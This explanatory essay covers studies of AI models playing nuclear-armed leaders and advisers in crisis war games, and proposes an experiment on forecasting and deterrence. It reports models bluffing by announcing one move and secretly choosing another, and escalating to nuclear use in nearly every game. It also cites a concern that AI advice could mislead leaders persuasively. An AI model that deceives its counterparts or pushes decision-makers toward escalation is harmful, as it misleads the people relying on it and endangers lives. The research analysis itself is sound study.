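Researchers use crisis games to study whether forecasting a rival's decisions makes war more likely, because they can't start a real nuclear crisis to find out. Players act as governments and respond as a dispute unfolds. In some recent games the players are AI models, and in others people play against a rival that uses AI or consult an adviser that does. Games also let researchers compare every forecast with what the rival did next, which is rarely possible with real leaders.

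### Three models as nuclear-armed leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. One state had better technology and 1,944 warheads, while the other had 347 warheads and a much larger army. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side holding more territory at the deadline would win.

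On each turn, a model assessed the crisis and its opponent's honesty, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced a move and secretly chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides moved at once, and neither saw the other's announcement until the turn was over. Announcements therefore gave no warning of that turn's move, but over several turns a model could judge how far to trust its opponent by comparing the opponent's announcements with its moves.

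The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number that the models could not see. Large military exercises counted as 40, a full-scale conventional assault as 80, a first tactical nuclear strike as 450 and all-out nuclear war as 1,000.

Because the game separated announcements from actions, Payne could measure bluffing. GPT-5.2's actions roughly matched its announcements 75 percent of the time, Claude's 72 percent and Gemini's 50 percent. Claude's matched much more often when the stakes were low, but once it reached the higher nuclear options, it usually went further than it had announced.

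The models' written assessments of each other were often perceptive. Claude described GPT-5.2 as a habitual bluffer, and GPT-5.2 noted that Claude would "jump rungs when it suits them". But GPT-5.2 attributed these jumps to poor judgment, whereas Claude described them as deliberate in its private explanations.

### How often the forecasts were right

Payne counted a forecast as accurate if it fell within 50 points of the opponent's actual move.

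| Model making the forecast | Within 50 points | Average error | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 85 | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 97 | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51% | 149 | 8% |

These figures are little help in judging the forecast a challenger most needs. Exercises and a full-scale assault are only 40 points apart on the scale, so a model that predicted exercises when its opponent launched a full-scale assault still counted as right. The scoring is much stricter for nuclear moves, because threatening to use a nuclear weapon and using one are 100 points apart. It would also help to know how often a model would have been right if it had always predicted that its opponent would do the same thing as on its last turn.

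The games still show how prediction can stop a threat from deterring. GPT-5.2 usually held back when there was no deadline, and its opponents learned to expect this. Its stronger nuclear force therefore did not deter them, and it lost all four of its open-ended games against other models. Cronin expects the same to happen to a defender whose rival can tell that its threats are empty.

In games with a deadline, the same expectation proved badly wrong. In one, the side with more territory after turn 15 would win everything, and GPT-5.2 was behind. It had announced conventional attacks and carried them out for five turns, so Claude predicted another. GPT-5.2 instead used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. In another game, Gemini forecast an all-out conventional effort on turn 19 of 20, but GPT-5.2 ordered multiple nuclear strikes. GPT-5.2 won 75 percent of its deadline games, while Claude's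 success rate fell from 100 percent without deadlines to 33 percent with them.

Both sides had information about the deadlines, so Claude and Gemini could have predicted that GPT-5.2's behavior would change. They relied too heavily on their opponent's past behavior, as American analysts did before the Cuban missile crisis. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the games without them, so Payne could not be sure that the deadline alone changed GPT-5.2's behavior.

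These results would matter directly if governments came to rely on AI advisers. A rival could run the same commercial model thousands of times and look for patterns. Claude, for example, threatened to destroy cities in 10 of its 14 games but never went further. A rival could exploit that limit, but GPT-5.2's behavior under deadlines shows that such a pattern can break when conditions change. Payne also expected newer versions to replace all three models soon, and a pattern found in one version may not appear in the next.

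### Why almost every game turned nuclear

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. In the remaining game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases a rule that simulated accidents turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Using a nuclear weapon made the opponent back down only 18 percent of the time by one of Payne's counts and 14 percent by another.

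The game's rules and briefings encouraged escalation. On each turn, territory shifted toward the side that had chosen the more extreme option, and a five-point lead won the game. A threat to destroy cities gained much more territory once someone had used a nuclear weapon. One briefing contained the line "success requires decisive nuclear action", and another contained a warning that backing down would look weak. A model that never made concessions may simply have been following its instructions.

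Payne also concluded that a war can speed up when each side believes the other's threats. Two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible and used nuclear weapons by turn 4, and their game ended on turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 rated each other just as highly and never used nuclear weapons, even though one side slowly lost territory. Because each pairing played only one game, this difference is better evidence of how the models differ than of how credibility affects escalation.

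Drawing conclusions about human leaders is even harder. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, or that human restraint since 1945 may owe more to luck than people think. His games cannot show which explanation is right because they had no human players to compare with the models.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that treating games between language models as studies of human conflict is a "category error". Like Johnson, they think the models escalate partly because strategists have written far more about threats than about restraint. They add that governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public and express their doubts in private. If this bias also affected a model's forecasts of real leaders, the forecasts would tend to treat bluffs as real threats. A challenger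 who trusted them would then attack less often, at least until someone corrected the bias.

### An AI that played Russia

Payne's states were imaginary, but a government wants to predict a particular rival. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game in which George Mason University's National Security Institute had ChatGPT 4.0 play Russia against 15 defense attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, near the Arctic islands of Svalbard, in waters where Norway has exclusive economic rights. The NATO players had to decide whether this was a commercial venture or a military encroachment.

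The researchers gave ChatGPT a behavioral model written as a detailed prompt. The model assigned weights to Russian institutions, with the largest for Putin's regime, and required one national decision each turn. It also penalized escalation according to the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. The weights could change during the game. If NATO used force, for example, the defense ministry's weight rose by 0.1.

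Many of the AI's moves were convincing. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. It also ordered undersea operations that Russia could deny. The attachés and four outside experts on Russia recognized this mix of pressure and deniability from real Russian behavior. Some NATO players wanted to keep up the pressure, while others feared losing the argument in public.

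But the experts found the AI too logical. It never made a nuclear threat, never tried a private call between heads of state and never reacted out of proportion to an insult. They thought the real Kremlin was more volatile, saw hostility even in well-meant Western actions, and would often accept material losses to avoid humiliation. The prompt gave Putin's regime the most weight but did not describe his temperament or appetite for risk. Its escalation penalty also rewarded caution.

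The simulated institutions were unrealistic too. The prompt left out the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, which runs many of its most aggressive covert operations. The AI's orders never ran into corruption, delays or false reports from subordinates. The AI also made factual mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland.

The AI seemed to keep up its pressure whatever NATO did. This was the most serious problem for studying deterrence, because a simulated rival that barely responds to its opponent cannot show whether a threat would deter the real one. Changing a weight by 0.1 might not change the AI's choice. Suppose, as an invented example, that the leadership has a weight of 0.6 and the military 0.2. The leadership rates a diplomatic protest at 8 and sending warships at 4, while the military rates them at 3 and 9.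 The protest scores 0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 3, or 5.4, and the warships score 4.2. If NATO uses force and the military's weight rises to 0.3, the scores become 5.7 and 5.1, so the AI still chooses the protest.

Wolfe recommends a profile of the leader, with triggers such as a humiliation that sharply increases his willingness to take risks. This might make the simulation more realistic, but somebody would have to estimate how strongly humiliation affects Putin, which is much of what the simulation is supposed to predict. It would also be hard to tell whether this had worked, because the experts judged whether the AI's moves were plausible and had no real Russian decision to compare them with. An accurate simulation of Khrushchev in 1962 might have failed such a test, because most American experts would have found missiles in Cuba implausible.

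### Where the escalation comes from

Payne's models used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, whereas the simulated Russia never threatened to use them. In another George Mason game, about Taiwan, the human team escalated while the AI tried to limit the confrontation, according to the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024). These games used different models, scenarios and rules, any of which might explain the difference.

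In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) changed one factor of a crisis game at a time. They work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. AI models played the leaders of Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-running border dispute. The models described their moves in their own words instead of picking from a list.

| Version of the game | Result |
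|---|---|
| Both sides set their own goals | No war, but some nuclear demonstrations |
| Red also had new tactical nuclear weapons | No war and no demonstrations |
| Red also had orders to settle the dispute on its own terms | Nuclear weapons used |

League and Dawson suspect that the goals set in a game cause escalation more than the model does. The models' training did not change between versions of the game, so a tendency to escalate learned from Cold War texts cannot be the whole explanation. That tendency might still matter when a model is told to win.

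League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. If each game had a 50% chance of nuclear use, three games in a row would still pass without it about one time in eight. Payne also gave the models goals and a list of moves, which League and Dawson did not. They therefore propose running a few hundred games with a single model and scenario, covering all four combinations of assigned or self-chosen goals and listed or free-form moves.

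They also caution that running a model repeatedly does not remove its bias. A thousand runs show precisely how that model behaves, but it may still be a poor guide to how anyone else would behave. In their games about the Napoleonic Wars, for instance, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A simulated president might likewise repeat a famous past decision in a crisis where the real president would choose differently.

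### Human players facing AI

Two exercises examined how human players respond to AI in a crisis. In early 2023 CSIS brought together 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience to play a nuclear power whose ally was in a maritime dispute with a nuclear rival. CSIS randomly divided them into two groups. One group knew how extensively the rival used AI, while the other knew only that the rival used it. Everything else was the same, including the rival's moves, which the organizers had scripted to become steadily more aggressive.

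The groups did not differ significantly in the overall severity of their first responses or in their estimates of the nuclear risk. But the group that was uncertain about the rival's AI chose more medium-strength moves to probe what the AI could do. After heavy conventional attacks, this group also retaliated significantly harder than the other, though still without nuclear weapons. A state that keeps its AI secret to seem stronger might therefore provoke a more forceful response.

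With only about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed real effects. If the true rates of choosing some response were 40 percent in one group and 60 percent in the other, a study of this size would detect the difference only about one time in five. The one significant difference could also be due to chance. CSIS compared the groups on six measures, and if the AI had no effect, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 percent test is about 26 percent. The game also could not test whether AI affects deterrence, because the rival followed its script whatever the players did.

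At the Carnegie Endowment, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) studied AI advice instead. For *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, they worked through a Chinese blockade of Taiwan with experts on technology and the region. The group had a hypothetical AI assistant that would suggest military actions and explain the likely consequences. The experts wanted to know how it had reached its recommendations before trusting them, and to compare its advice with that of the people in the room. The AI slowed the discussion because it gave the group another set of recommendations to consider.

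This is mildly reassuring about automation bias, but the participants were experts in a workshop, not leaders with minutes to decide. One participant compared having the AI there to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh worried that pressure to agree with such an adviser, especially when time was short, could sideline even very experienced experts.

The experts also struggled to interpret China's moves when intelligence suggested that an AI was making Beijing's decisions, because an aggressive move could have been either intentional or a malfunction. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg that suggests people would not be more forgiving because an AI was involved. Participants were more willing to retaliate when an AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was responsible.

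### Mapping possibilities and predicting decisions

A simulation can help planners find ways a crisis might develop even if it can't reliably estimate how likely a leader is to make a particular decision. Some players in the CSIS game, for example, realized that attacking a rival's communications could leave the rival's AI with outdated information, making its advice worse. Planners could act on this, perhaps by leaving some communications alone, without knowing how likely the bad advice was.

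Leo Keay argues for mapping in the RUSI essay on AI and nuclear war. He gives a language model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, then runs scenarios such as a war over Taiwan in 2030 hundreds of times. In his simulations, nuclear weapons are usually used when one side is about to lose a regional war, not when its survival is at stake. Their use tends to stay limited, and most wars end in stalemate or bargaining. He found the same pattern in exercises with people, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because he had already given the model lessons from war games.

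Keay rejects prediction as a goal, but that limit is hard to maintain. In January he and Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (2026), a report on an exercise. In August Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, urged the Pentagon to use AI to understand how a war might escalate. He imagined a model that estimates how China would respond if American conventional weapons destroyed a naval base on Hainan island: a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, 20 percent of no response, 10 percent of a nuclear strike on Guam and 2 percent of one on Hawaii.

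Those numbers are forecasts that put the total chance of nuclear retaliation at 12 percent, too high for a commander who would accept no more than 4 percent. If an analyst then rewrote one sentence about China's objectives and the total fell to 3 percent, the commander would approve the strike, although nothing in China had changed. League and Dawson's third game suggests that a single instruction can make that much difference, and there is no past attack on Hainan to check the forecasts against.

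Peters wants humans to keep the decision and treat the model as one of several sources of advice. He argues that if AI predicts an adversary better than people do, it would be irresponsible not to use it. That argument is strong if AI can be shown to predict better, but a realistic-looking simulation doesn't show this. Johnson fears that leaders will act on such "synthetic foresight" as if it were a reliable forecast. Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, adds that better AI may make fewer routine errors but mislead people more convincingly when it is wrong. For example, it might persuade a leader that an enemy's nuclear forces are easier to destroy than they are.

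The Carnegie experts' questions suggest that people do not automatically accept what AI tells them, but neither Johnson nor Calabria has tested how leaders respond to a vivid simulation under pressure. Analysts could reduce the danger by reporting which assumptions lead to nuclear use instead of how often it occurs. Panda and Reddie would keep people as the players and use AI to write scenarios, suggest what an adversary might do and analyze the records afterward.

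### An experiment on deterrence

None of these games tested whether a forecast of a defender's choice makes a challenger more likely to attack. An experiment could test this by giving only some of the human challengers an opponent model, which is software that predicts a particular rival's decisions, as DARPA hopes Kallisti will.

Pairs of people would play for money, using the payoffs from the worked example. A challenger who seizes an island gains 40 points if the defender yields and loses 60 if the defender fights. Every defender loses 50 points by yielding. A resolved defender loses 30 points by fighting, and a bluffer loses 80. Only the defender knows which type he is. He sends the challenger a written warning, then privately records whether he would fight if attacked. The challenger reads the warning, receives a forecast if his group gets one, estimates the chance of a fight, and decides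 whether to attack.

Because every defender records a plan, researchers could also score the forecasts that persuaded challengers not to attack, which real governments cannot do. After a randomly chosen half of the attacks, the defender would be allowed to reconsider the plan. This would show how often people change their minds after a rival defies them.

In the first stage, a computer would produce each forecast by copying the defender's plan and reversing it at a fixed rate, so that researchers control the accuracy. One group would get forecasts that are 80 percent accurate and know it. Two groups would get forecasts that are only 55 percent accurate. One of these would know the true figure, while the other would know only that the system had been right 90 percent of the time on some easy practice questions. The worked example predicts these results if challengers reason correctly from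 the accuracy they believe in, and if the last group believes in 90 percent:

| Forecast given to the challenger | Attack, half of defenders resolved | War, half resolved | Attack, 30% resolved | War, 30% resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| 80% accurate, accuracy known | 50% | 10% | 62% | 6% |
| 55% accurate, accuracy known | 0% | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| 55% accurate, believed to be 90% | 50% | 22.5% | 52% | 13.5% |

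Real players would not match these figures exactly, but the differences between groups would still be useful. If good forecasts did not lead to more attacks when half of the defenders were resolved, vague threats would withstand prediction better than the example suggests. If challengers followed a system they knew was only 55 percent accurate, that would be evidence of automation bias. The challengers' own estimates would show whether they had misjudged the chance of a fight or understood it and attacked anyway.

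In the second stage, a real AI system would make the forecasts from the defenders' warnings and their choices in earlier rounds. Half of the defenders would know about the system. Researchers could measure how accurate it was, and whether the defenders who knew about it hid their intentions better and bluffed less. Challengers could also demand the island before attacking, which would show how often bluffing defenders give it up without a fight.

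The experiment would need many players because wars are less common than attacks. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in the rate of war from 5 to 15 percent, each group would need about 140 pairs. The eight groups in the table would therefore need about 1,120 pairs, far more than researchers could recruit from experienced officials. They could run the full experiment with members of the public and repeat the most important comparison with officials.

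Players who risk only a few dollars might attack more readily than real leaders who risk losing a city. The experiment would therefore be better at showing how forecasts change people's decisions than how often real crises would end in war. The second stage also would not show how well AI can predict a president's decisions, because laboratory players leave a neater record of comparable choices than any president does.

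A variation could test crisis stability. Both players would have the payoffs from Schelling's burglar game and move at the same time, and some would receive a warning that the other was about to strike. In the earlier calculation, a 90 percent accurate warning was enough to make a leader strike, even though nearly a third of such warnings were false. Researchers could require some players to wait or consult a second person, and count how many mistaken first strikes this prevented.
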